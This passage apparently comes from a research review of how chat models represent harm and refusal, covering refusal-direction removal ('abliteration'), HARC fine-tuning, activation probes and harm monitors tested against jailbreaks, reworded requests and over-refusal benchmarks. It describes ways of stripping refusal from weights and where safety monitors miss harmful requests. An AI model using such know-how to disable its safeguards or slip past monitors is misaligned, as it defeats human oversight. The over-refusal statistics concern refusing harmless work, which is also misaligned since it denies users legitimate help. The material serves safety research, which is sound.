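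In the exploratory report *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace used far more data and found more structure. They took up to 1,000 prompts for each of seven categories and computed difference-of-means directions in Olmo 3 7B at 39 points during training. The directions for violence, financial crime, non-violent crime and drugs formed a fairly tight cluster. Hate speech and discrimination were further away, and privacy was the clearest outlier. All seven had something in common with a general harm direction, but they never merged into a single direction.

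Part of this structure was already present when the model's weights were random, so that part must have come from the words and format of the prompts. This makes the tight cluster and the outlier weaker evidence about how the model understands harm, although the arrangement changed considerably early in training.

If a model represents harm with a shared component and a separate component for each category, removing the shared one leaves some information about harm in the activations. A probe for harm in general might fall to chance accuracy while a probe for privacy violations still worked. Testing only the general probe would miss this, just as testing one kind of refusal misses the others.

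### Training can change the geometry

The angle between two directions depends on the model and its stage of training. Maruyama and Pace found that harm directions from nearby points in Olmo's training were similar, but they shifted together between stages, most clearly when training on example conversations began. Directions taken from any stage after that steered the finished model much more effectively than directions from late pretraining. All the categories moved in nearly the same way, so the cause was probably a general change in the model's activations, with little specific to harm.

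Deliberate training can change the geometry further. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, trained models so that harmful and harmless prompts overlapped along one estimated axis. Linear classifiers could still distinguish the prompts almost perfectly along other axes.

The fine-tuning method in *HARC* aims to make every harmful request activate both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction. Let p_harm be the cosine between the activation at the instruction token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine between the activation at the template token and the refusal direction. Training then minimizes these losses:

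harmful prompt: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

The margin m is the level that both readings should reach on harmful prompts. With m = 0.5, a harmful prompt with readings of 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal has a harm loss of 0 and a refusal loss of 0.4, so training raises only the refusal reading. On harmless prompts, training pushes any positive reading down to 0. The method applies the same losses to the two directions from the reply, which matters when a model detects the harm only after it has started generating the reply.

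*HARC* calls this coupling, but neither loss makes one reading depend on the other. Each loss is a sum of two separate penalties, which train the model to raise both readings on the same prompts. That makes harm and refusal more correlated, and it may or may not create a causal link between them. As intended, the cosine between the two directions rose sharply after training in the layers that the loss targeted, and it stayed higher in the layers after them.

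Two further terms complete the training. One teaches the model to write refusals to harmful prompts, and the other, which has the largest weight, keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Comparing versions with and without these terms shows what the coupling losses contribute. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

| Training | Harmfulness under attack | Over-refusal on XSTest | Average capability |
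| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.49 | 10.9% | 0.680 |
| Refusal examples | 0.18 | 23.9% | 0.657 |
| Refusal examples, harmless replies kept close | 0.23 | 6.5% | 0.675 |
| The same with coupling losses | 0.12 | 3.5% | 0.684 |

The first column shows how a judge rated the replies to three kinds of jailbreak, rescaled so that 0 is best and 1 is worst. Capability is the average score on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and conversation.

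Training on refusal examples alone made the model safer but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. Most of the improvement in over-refusal came from keeping harmless replies close to the original model's, which doesn't involve coupling. Adding the coupling losses then halved the harmfulness rating and reduced over-refusal a little more. In Qwen-2.5-7B, they lowered the rating from 0.40 to 0.17 and over-refusal from 9.6% to 2.6%. On a second over-refusal test, the fully trained Llama model refused 8.1% of the prompts, slightly more than the original model's 7.4%.

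The researchers attribute the preserved capability to the method acting on a subspace of only two dimensions. The coupling losses do measure only that subspace, but training adjusts about 84 million added weights throughout the network, and nothing confines their effects to two dimensions. The term that keeps harmless replies close to the original is a simpler explanation for the stable benchmark scores.

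The results show that developers can strengthen the association between harm and refusal without making a model refuse more harmless requests on XSTest. This depends heavily on recognition, because a model that barely recognizes the harm in a request has little signal to associate with refusal. Llama's rating on requests disguised as code fell only from 0.35 to 0.29, and these prompts stayed close to harmless ones on both directions after training. Someone with access to the weights can also undo the association with a modest amount of further training. The researchers suggest that this is because the method changes so little of the model's representation.

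## What happens to one when the other is removed

Some open chat models also circulate in versions that are meant not to refuse, made by removing a refusal direction from the weights. If a model recognized harm only through that direction, the altered version could no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In April 2026 Llorente-Saguer tested whether altered versions still can.

### Harm stays readable without refusal

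The experiment covered 12 small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. They came from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned chat model, and a version of that chat model with its refusal direction removed. In each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a harm direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, then used it to score new prompts, many from datasets not used in the fitting. Llorente-Saguer first removed the final punctuation from every prompt, because the main set of harmful prompts always ended in a full stop and the harmless set almost never did, so the full stop alone would have separated them almost perfectly.

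The mean AUROC across the 12 models was 0.982:

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Refusal removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.979 | 0.974 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.970 | 0.981 | 0.980 |

Llorente-Saguer reports that the refusal-removed models match their instruction-tuned counterparts to within 0.003, although the individual results show gaps of up to 0.007, which is still very small. The gaps are larger at a strict threshold. With false alarms held to 1%, the share of harmful prompts detected in Qwen2.5 fell from 83% to 72%, but both figures are uncertain enough that the difference may be noise.

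In a harder test, Llorente-Saguer applied the instruction-tuned model's harm direction to the refusal-removed model. This direction scored at most 0.003 lower than one fitted to the refusal-removed model itself, so the harm signal was still readable along the same direction.

The base models had no training in refusal, yet harm was about as easy to read from them as from the chat models, so this kind of recognition doesn't depend on refusal. This also makes the main result less surprising. A probe can probably separate bomb-making from baking in any model that represents what a request is about, and an edit would have to damage the model's representation of the text to prevent that. The result shows that the information is still present after the edit, but not that the edited model would still call the request harmful if asked.

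Llorente-Saguer did not measure how often the altered models still refused. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that models from the same maker also behave differently on unrelated decisions, so the edit probably changed more than refusal. Model size seems to matter less, since results were similar in Qwen3.5 models of up to 9 billion parameters.

### Two harm directions in one layer

The directions in the table come from max-pooling, which summarizes a whole prompt as one vector by taking the largest value of each coordinate at any token. If a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), the pooled vector is (3, 2). Researchers typically compute a refusal direction from the activation at the last template token instead. These two methods gave the directions that were about 73° apart in the same layer of the four instruction-tuned models.

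To find out how much of the harm signal each direction holds, Llorente-Saguer ran a projection-and-refit test:

1. Compute the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts.
2. Project it out of every vector.
3. Fit a new direction to the edited vectors.
4. Measure its AUROC on new prompts.

The two means now coincide, so their difference can't give the new direction. Llorente-Saguer instead searched for the direction that most often ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

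| Model | Max-pooling, before | After refit | Template token, before | After refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.992 | 0.516 | 0.991 | 0.719 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.985 | 0.540 | 0.988 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.999 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.983 | 0.680 | 0.994 | 0.788 |
| Mean | 0.987 | 0.598 | 0.993 | 0.780 |

With max-pooling, one direction held nearly all the linear signal. After its removal, the mean was 0.598, below the 0.67 that a random direction averaged on the unedited vectors of the same four models. Much more of the signal survived at the template token, but how much is uncertain, because a second run of what appears to be the same test gives 0.601 for Llama and 0.729 for Gemma, which would lower the mean to 0.71.

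A score above 0.5 is compatible with linear guardedness, because that guarantee doesn't cover new prompts or rankings. The difference of means estimated from only 100 prompts per class also misses part of the true difference, and the part that remains after projection can still help separate the classes along a new direction.

Llorente-Saguer then removed the template-token direction from the max-pooled vectors, which changed the AUROC for detecting harm by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer takes this as further evidence that the two directions are nearly orthogonal, but the result mostly follows from the 73° angle between them. Removing one direction leaves sin 73°, or 96%, of the other's length.

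The two harm directions are 73° apart (a cosine of 0.29), which makes them far more similar than chance would predict in a space of about a thousand dimensions. Random directions were on average 88° from the max-pooled harm direction.

A max-pooled vector may not match any activation in the model. In the example above, no token has the activation (3, 2), and no later layer receives it. Removing a direction from pooled vectors therefore changes only a summary of the prompt and can't affect the model's behaviour. The test is useful for showing what a monitor could still detect, but it doesn't show which direction the model uses.

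"The harm direction" means the direction that separates two sets of prompts under one way of reading the activations. Anyone who claims that an edit erased harm information, or left it intact, has to give the token position and any pooling used, because the accuracy of one reading can fall close to chance while that of another barely changes.

Instruction tuning also rotated the max-pooled direction by 17° to 39° in three model families, and the base model's direction still worked well on the chat model. In Gemma, the direction rotated by 73°. The base model's direction had an AUROC of 0.922 on the Gemma chat model, while a newly fitted one had 0.979. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the base model's direction detected 18% of harmful prompts and the new one detected 75%. A monitor fitted before instruction tuning could therefore have failed badly even though the harm signal was intact.

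### Moral judgment after refusal is removed

Information that can be read from a model's activations is a weak form of recognition, so it also matters whether the model can still make judgments after its refusal is removed. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in September 2026 in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, mainly on the chat model OLMo-3-7B. Its developers have released checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can see when a representation forms.

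The study covers morality in general, not only harm. Reblitz-Richardson compared moral texts with similar neutral ones, for example a text about a shopper returning extra change with one about a shopper counting it. Three collections of texts gave three difference-of-means directions, which together span a moral subspace.

After the refusal direction was removed, a linear probe still identified moral content with 100% accuracy. The probe had also scored 100% at every earlier stage of training, so this result cannot rule out a partial loss. The behavioural result is better evidence. The model chose the right moral judgment in 36 of 48 scenarios (75%) before the edit and 35 (73%) after it.

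In a comparison across models, the effect of removing refusal depended on the family:

| Model | Judgment accuracy before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3 | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.5% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 75% | 60.4% |

Removing the direction associated with refusal made Llama judge seven fewer of the 48 scenarios correctly. Removing random directions at the same strength left its accuracy at about 75%, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. A weaker version of the edit made it judge four fewer correctly without changing its refusal rate. The direction associated with refusal therefore also carries something Llama uses for moral judgment.

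These tests measure moral judgment, which overlaps with harm recognition but isn't the same. A model might judge a story about theft correctly and still misjudge a request for help stealing something. The direct test would be to ask the edited model whether a request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with unedited models.

### A late and quiet direction

Reblitz-Richardson argues that refusal is easy to separate from moral understanding in OLMo-3 because refusal forms later. To look for a precursor, Reblitz-Richardson computed the difference between the base model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between this difference and the chat model's refusal direction was only 0.155, but this is about twice the 95th percentile for comparable random directions (0.070), so the base model contains a weak precursor. Over 13 late checkpoints, the precursor settled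 into its final form but got no closer to the chat model's refusal direction.

By contrast, the moral subspace reached a cosine of 0.999 with its final pretraining form. Reblitz-Richardson compares this with the 0.155 for refusal, which exaggerates the difference, because 0.999 is between two stages of pretraining and 0.155 is between the base and chat models. Instruction tuning rotated the moral subspace by about 40°, to a cosine of 0.757, which is the figure to compare with 0.155. The gap is still large, but part of it may arise because the study read refusal at a chat template token, which may have had little meaning in a base model that has no chat template.

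Activations also vary little along the refusal direction. Its variance ranked at the very bottom when compared with random directions drawn to match the overall spread of the activations. The base model's precursor to this direction was at the 37th percentile, so the low variance arose with the later training.

Variance helps explain why removing a direction might do little damage elsewhere. If a has length 1, projecting it out changes the activations by an average squared distance of

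variance along a + (mean along a)²

If the activations' mean and variance along the removed directions are both small, later layers receive almost the same input as before. Low variance alone isn't enough, because the projection also removes the mean, and the model may depend on that constant offset. The variance also depends on the prompts. Activations will vary more along a refusal direction across a mix of refused and answered requests than across ordinary text.

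### Right angles in a small space

In OLMo-3, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.10 with a moral-judgment direction computed at the same template token. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, even unrelated directions are usually closer to a right angle than that. But the activations at this token use far fewer dimensions, as measured by the participation ratio:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

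Each λ is the variance along one principal axis of the activations. Four axes with equal variance give a ratio of 4²/4 = 4. If the variances are 9, 1, 0 and 0, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one axis. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives a similar example, a ten-dimensional subspace with an effective dimension of about two.

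| Model | Participation ratio at the template token |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 |

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ratio can be badly wrong when computed from few samples. Reblitz-Richardson used 240 texts for most of these models. Sampling error probably doesn't explain the low values at the template token, since the ratio was 42 to 97 at the last content token of the same texts in the three models with figures for both positions. Rescaling every coordinate to equal variance raises the template-token values to between 13 and 20, which is still low.

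In a space of about 15 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.26 in magnitude, compared with 0.016 in 4,096 dimensions. For OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson estimates that 95% of unrelated pairs have a cosine of 0.41 or less. Roughly a third would have a cosine of 0.10 or less. Chance is therefore enough to explain the low value, which Reblitz-Richardson describes as a sign of active separation. A moderate real connection could also produce a cosine below 0.41 and go undetected.

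Tests of whether a direction lies in a subspace are unreliable at the template token. A random direction in n dimensions has, on average, about √(k/n) of its length inside a k-dimensional subspace. For a three-dimensional moral subspace, that is 0.03 when n is 4,096 but 0.45 when n is 14.7. Reblitz-Richardson projected each of the three moral directions onto the other two at this token and got scores between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions scored up to 0.557. Because the test can't distinguish moral directions from random ones here, it can't show that refusal is free of moral content. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), a companion paper, reports that such tests fail at the template position across architectures.

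This probably also affects the evidence on harm and refusal. Researchers often take the harmfulness direction from the instruction token and the refusal direction from the template token. If differences at the template token are confined to a few dimensions, they will have a low cosine similarity with most directions taken from other tokens, whatever concepts the directions represent. The 73° angle between the two harm directions may have the same cause.

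### Copying harm from one request to another

Because little can be concluded from the angles, Reblitz-Richardson also ran an interchange test, a form of activation patching. It uses pairs of closely matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. While OLMo-3 processes one request, the test replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding part from the other request. It then measures the effect at the template token, separately along the refusal direction and the moral-judgment direction.

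The test varies how much gets copied. For k moral directions, the result is

R(k) = shift when only those k directions are copied / shift when everything is copied

If refusal depended on the model's wider moral understanding, R(k) for refusal should keep rising as k grows, as it does for judgment.

| Moral directions copied | R(k) for judgment | R(k) for refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
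| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept changing the judgment reading, but the refusal reading levelled off after three. Copying a single harm direction moved refusal by 0.33 of the full amount, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions did. Copying random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm and makes little use of the wider moral subspace.

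The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. The harm direction reproduced only a third of the full effect, which leaves much of what moves the refusal reading unidentified. The rest could be harm information in other directions, or another difference between the paired requests, such as their wording.

The evidence is also limited to one model and 42 pairs of requests. In a related comparison on the same pairs, the estimated gap between judgment and refusal was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39. Reblitz-Richardson calculates that about 140 pairs would be needed to settle whether there is a gap. The refusal plateau recurred less clearly in 19 new pairs, but the replication did not retest the judgment figures, which come from pairs common to every run. Both judgment and refusal were also measured internally, and on a separate set of graded requests, OLMo-3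 refused only about 17% of even the most harmful ones.

Other models gave different results:

| Model | Refusal | Judgment | Refusal, harm direction only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-3, main test | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, earlier layer | 0.43 | 0.53 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1, earlier layer | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, projecting out the moral subspace changed refusal as much as judgment, and changed refusal much more than projecting out the harm direction alone did. This fits the finding that removing refusal from Llama worsens its moral judgment. Qwen falls in between, and with 19 pairs its result is indeterminate. The two rows for OLMo-3 show that the layer also matters. At the depth used for Llama, the gap between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 is only 0.10.

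The evidence for GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, is only correlational. During its reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. Reasoning text supplied by the experimenter could also switch the model from refusing to complying or from complying to refusing, so its refusals depend partly on the reasoning text that precedes them.

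### The asymmetry

Together these results suggest that recognition can survive without refusal but refusal depends on recognition, as one would expect if the model refuses because it has recognized harm. This is consistent with the base models, which carry a harm signal without any refusal training, and with Sarvam-30B, where adding the harm axis produced refusals. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) report in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* that suppressing a harm direction also lowers refusal. However, their edit may have weakened refusal directly, because they read that direction at the last token, where harm and refusal are hard to tell apart, and did not compare it with random directions.

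Part of the asymmetry may come from how researchers measure recognition and refusal. The main evidence that recognition survives comes from newly fitted probes, while the evidence that refusal is impaired comes from behaviour, which can change even if the information is still present. If researchers measured refusal with probes and recognition through behaviour, refusal might look more robust and recognition more fragile. Llama's lower score on moral judgment is some evidence for this.

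One experiment on OLMo-3 measured both moral judgment and refusal from the model's behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson projected the refusal direction out of the activations and found that accuracy on 120 moral judgments barely changed, from 74.2% to 75.0%. Projecting out the moral-judgment direction increased refusal: of 100 harmful requests, 12 changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. Projecting out random directions changed none of these outcomes.

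The asymmetry appears here too, but in an unexpected form. If the model refused because it disapproved of a request, removing its moral judgment should have made it refuse less. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether judgment feeds into refusal or the removed direction merely lay close to the mechanism that controls refusal. In the same experiment, projecting out the refusal direction turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers. This edit disturbed refusal without removing it, so the stable moral judgments are weaker evidence that judgment doesn't depend on refusal than they would be after a complete removal.

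A model can refuse without recognizing harm when it doesn't know the answer or the request is ambiguous. For harmful requests, the harm signal may reach the refusal mechanism by several routes. If the model still refuses after one harm direction is removed, it may be recognizing the harm through another. Only a probe refitted at several positions and layers could reveal this.

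## Whether a harm reading tracks harm, wording or the planned refusal

A probe that separates harmful from harmless requests may be detecting harm, the prompt's wording, or an upcoming refusal. Harm and refusal usually occur together, and harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets, which a probe can tell apart by topic words or phrasing. On ordinary test prompts, all three kinds of probe look equally good. Their results differ on harmful requests that the model answers, harmless requests that it refuses, and harmless requests phrased in alarming words.

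### Judgment and plan

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested 38 ways of reading harm from the activations of 15 chat models. They treat a monitor's score for a prompt as a mixture:

score = a × judgment + b × plan + noise

The judgment combines features of the request that bear on harm, such as its topic and the act it asks for. The plan rises with the model's probability of refusing. A score with a large b may detect harm well on ordinary prompts, but it is a poor check on the model because a rewording that makes the model less inclined to refuse also lowers the score, and a harmless request that the model is about to refuse raises it. The researchers call a monitor more faithful the more the judgment dominates its score.

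The scores alone do not reveal a and b, because the model forms its plan from the same features of the request. But models disagree about what to refuse. Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. Let π_AB be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and π_BA the same for B. The disagreement statistic is

Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

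Suppose that A and B disagree on four prompts and make the same judgment of each:

| Prompt | Refused by | Judgment | A's judgment + plan | B's judgment + plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 | A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

There are four ways to pair a prompt that A refused with one that it answered. If both monitors report only the judgment, the refused prompt scores higher in three of these pairs, so π_AB is 0.75. B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, so its refused prompt scores higher in only one pair, and π_BA is 0.25. Π is therefore 0, as it is for any score that the two models share. In the last two columns, each monitor adds 0.4 to the judgment when its own model is going to refuse. This raises π_AB to 1 and π_BA to 0.75, so Π is 0.75.

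A Π near 0 rules out only a refusal plan specific to the model, because a plan shared by all the models would also cancel out. A reading that tracks a real plan can also have a Π well below 1. The model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal word had a Π of 0.45, partly because the refusal labels, which come from the full reply, contain errors.

Mishra and colleagues applied the test to Latent Guard, Zhao and colleagues' monitor, which compares a request's activations with the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. The median Π was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. In a related test, among harmful prompts that the other models had refused equally often, the score predicted a model's own refusals with an AUROC of 0.59 at the instruction token and 0.76 at the template token. The instruction-token score was least independent of refusal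 on harmless prompts, where it still predicted the model's own mistaken refusals in 6 of the 15 models.

This supports the separation that Zhao and colleagues proposed, and it avoids a weakness in their evidence. For the comparison at the instruction token, they ran the models without the template tokens to decide which requests counted as answered. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this with 18 models, refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as answered rose from 39 to 226, but the share that the model had actually complied with fell from 88% to 10%.

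The link between a harm reading and refusal depends on the layer as well as the token position. At the template token, readings from early layers were as independent of refusal as readings at the instruction token, and the link appeared only about 40% to 50% of the way through the network.

### When refusal weakens in the same model

Π compares different models, whereas Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared versions of the same model in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained harm probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 versions fine-tuned on harmless data. Such fine-tuning can weaken refusal, and in 84 of these versions compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points.

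The researchers measured how far apart the harmful and harmless scores were, relative to their spread. The table gives the median share of the original separation that remained:

| Position | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction token | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Template token | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the template token, separation fell as compliance rose, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Within a single model, the harmful requests it answered had moved furthest toward the harmless side. Some of the change at this position is unrelated to harm, since a probe for request length also lost separation there. But the length probe kept 0.58 of its separation where refusal had weakened and 0.72 elsewhere, a much smaller contrast than the harm probes showed. Refitted harm probes kept 0.67 where refusal had weakened, so part of the original probes' loss came from information moving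 to other directions.

One would expect a stable reading at the instruction token if the probe detects a judgment of harm, but also if it detects vocabulary, because further training doesn't change the words in the request.

### How much the words explain

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes were over 98% accurate and the word counter usually over 95%. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept its structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classed 63% to 92% of these harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers rephrased these versions, the probes classed at least 83% of them correctly. This suggests that the probes had largely learned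 the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

The same problem appears when a probe is tested on a new dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) trained probes for harmful requests and prompt attacks on 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test sets, gave AUROCs 8.0 to 16.5 points higher than testing on a dataset left out of training. A classifier could also identify a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy, and the subspace it used partly overlapped with the safety-relevant one. Projecting out a "harm" subspace fitted to such data would therefore also remove some of the datasets' style.

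XSTest uses the same alarming words in safe and unsafe prompts, so vocabulary is a poor guide to harm. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models' activations for XSTest prompts and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. So the activations carry something about harm that simple text features miss, and a planned refusal is unlikely to explain the probes' performance in base models.

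The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a benchmark that combines toxic prompts with harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes had AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the classifier. They flagged 29% to 42% of the harmful-sounding but harmless prompts, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes respond partly to the appearance of harm.

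Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, report a much higher AUROC of 0.997 on English XSTest prompts in a Qwen2.5 chat model. Their random split of the prompts probably inflates this number, because closely related prompts could appear in both the training and test sets. Reading the last token of the templated prompt probably inflates it too, because the planned refusal is readable there.

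Their main finding is that the English probe works much less well in some other languages, and that an easy set of harmless prompts had hidden most of this loss. With harmless prompts from an unrelated dataset, the probe still had AUROCs of at least 0.977 in Telugu, Swahili and Amharic. With XSTest prompts, these fell to 0.791, 0.786 and 0.561. Poor translation can't fully explain the drop, because the Vietnamese translations measured about the same in quality as the Telugu ones, yet the probe's AUROC in Vietnamese was 0.981.

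### Same topic, different request

The safe prompts in XSTest are often about a different topic from the unsafe ones, such as software instead of murder. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built a harder test from 450 pairs of requests on the same topic, one asking for harmful help and the other for legitimate work. For example, one request might ask for help deploying malware and the other for help analysing it for an authorized investigation.

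Schwarz fitted a difference-of-means direction in each of five models to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, then applied it unchanged to the main set of 70 pairs:

| Reading | AUROC, ordinary prompts | AUROC, matched pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations | 0.996 to 0.999 | 0.701 to 0.860 |
| Word or character counts | 0.976 to 0.987 | 0.535 to 0.567 |

Harm readings from the activations again did better than those from the text, but thresholds chosen on ordinary prompts flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the pairs, along with 94% to 100% of the harmful ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of safe XSTest prompts, so testing on XSTest alone would not have revealed the problem.

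Within a pair, the harmful request still scored higher in 83% to 93% of cases. Both results are possible because scores can differ more between topics than between the two requests in a pair. Suppose a malware pair scores 8 for the harmful request and 7 for the harmless one, and a fraud pair scores 5 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold low enough to flag the harmful fraud request also flags the harmless malware request.

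These failures come partly from the training data and the method. Schwarz trained classifiers on activations from some of the pairs in three models, and they separated the remaining pairs with AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995. Classifiers trained the same way on word and character counts reached about 0.955, and combining the counts with activations brought no detectable improvement. A difference of means computed after whitening reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on any pairs. Whitening gives less weight to directions along which prompts vary anyway, which could include topic, but this version also used a larger and more varied training set, so either change could explain the improvement.

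### Harm monitors against the model's own refusals

To see how useful an independent reading is, Mishra and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,248 requests reworded to make harmful ones look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. For example, some harmful requests gave a legitimate-sounding reason, and some harmless ones contained violent words.

They treated the model's refusal as a competing monitor. Its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses, with a median of 4.5%. Each monitor's threshold was the one at which it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The medians across the 15 models were:

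| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own refusal | n/a | 0.321 |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 0.62 | 0.225 |
| Latent Guard, template token | 0.779 | 0.439 |
| Linear probe, instruction token | 0.809 | 0.315 |
| TF-IDF classifier | 0.75 | 0.239 |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.794 | 0.327 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 0.395 |

TF-IDF counts words and word pairs and gives rare ones more weight. A classifier using these counts ranked harm better than Latent Guard did at the instruction token in every model. Latent Guard was trained on 200 examples and the TF-IDF classifier on 4,000, but training Latent Guard on the same 4,000 raised its AUROC only to 0.65.

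The linear probe did far better from the same position, so the instruction token contains more information than Latent Guard extracts. But the probe was only about as good as a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are general-purpose vectors from a separate text model. It was clearly better only on harmful requests with persuasive reasons attached, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher.

At the template token, Latent Guard caught more harmful prompts than refusal did. The medians differ by 0.118 (0.439 − 0.321), but the median gain within a model was only 0.074. The numbers differ because each median comes from a different model:

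| Model | Refusal | Template-token reading | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | **0.321** | 0.484 | 0.163 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.306 | **0.439** | 0.133 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.255 | 0.329 | **0.074** |

The bold values are medians across all 15 models. The paired gain of 0.074 is more meaningful because it compares each model's reading with that model's own refusals.

Even this gain probably doesn't reflect a better judgment of harm. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, which misses refusals that use other phrases. When an external language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the list had classed as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitized or differently worded refusals. A continuous score can register these near-refusals, so part of the gain comes from outperforming the phrase list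 rather than the model's actual behaviour.

Retraining also suggests that the template-token reading reflects the planned refusal rather than a judgment of harm. If it reflected a judgment of harm, more harm labels should have improved it. Instead, with more labels it followed the plan more closely and became less useful. A linear probe at this position caught 0.082 more than refusal did when trained on 200 examples, but 0.025 less when trained on 4,000, and its Π fell from 0.25 to 0.12.

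The 38 readings combine different methods, positions and training sets. Those with a Π of 0.18 or less had a median gain over refusal of at most 0.03, and those with a Π of 0.25 or more had a median gain of 0.04 to 0.10. No reading had a Π between 0.18 and 0.25.

### The exception for alarming words

The independent readings did detect harm better than refusal when the harmless prompts merely sounded alarming. Mishra and colleagues made such prompts by changing one or two words in ordinary instructions, such as a request for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. With the threshold set on these harmless prompts alone, the linear probe at the instruction token caught 0.471 more of the harmful prompts than refusal did. The gain over refusal was only 0.034 for the best sentence-embedding classifier and 0.031 for Llama Guard 3. The probe's Π was 0.09, so it was not just reproducing the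 model's decision.

The probe's training data included many harmless prompts that contained alarming words, which surely helped. But the embedding classifier was trained on the same prompts and did not learn to ignore those words, so the activations made it easier to learn the distinction between harmful prompts and harmless ones with alarming wording.

The probe had learned to discount one misleading surface feature, but not jailbreak style. At the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests written in that style, while the models refused only 4% of them. When the researchers set the threshold on those prompts instead, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts was 7.9 percentage points lower than that of refusal.

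### Independent readings with shared mistakes

A monitor that doesn't depend on the model's plan to refuse can still miss the harmful requests that the model answers. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote harmful requests to be more or less explicit while keeping their intent fixed. When the wording was least explicit, seven monitors, including text classifiers and activation probes, caught refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones. Latent Guard caught 66% of the refused requests and 24% of the answered ones. The harm reading at the instruction token fell as the wording became less explicit.

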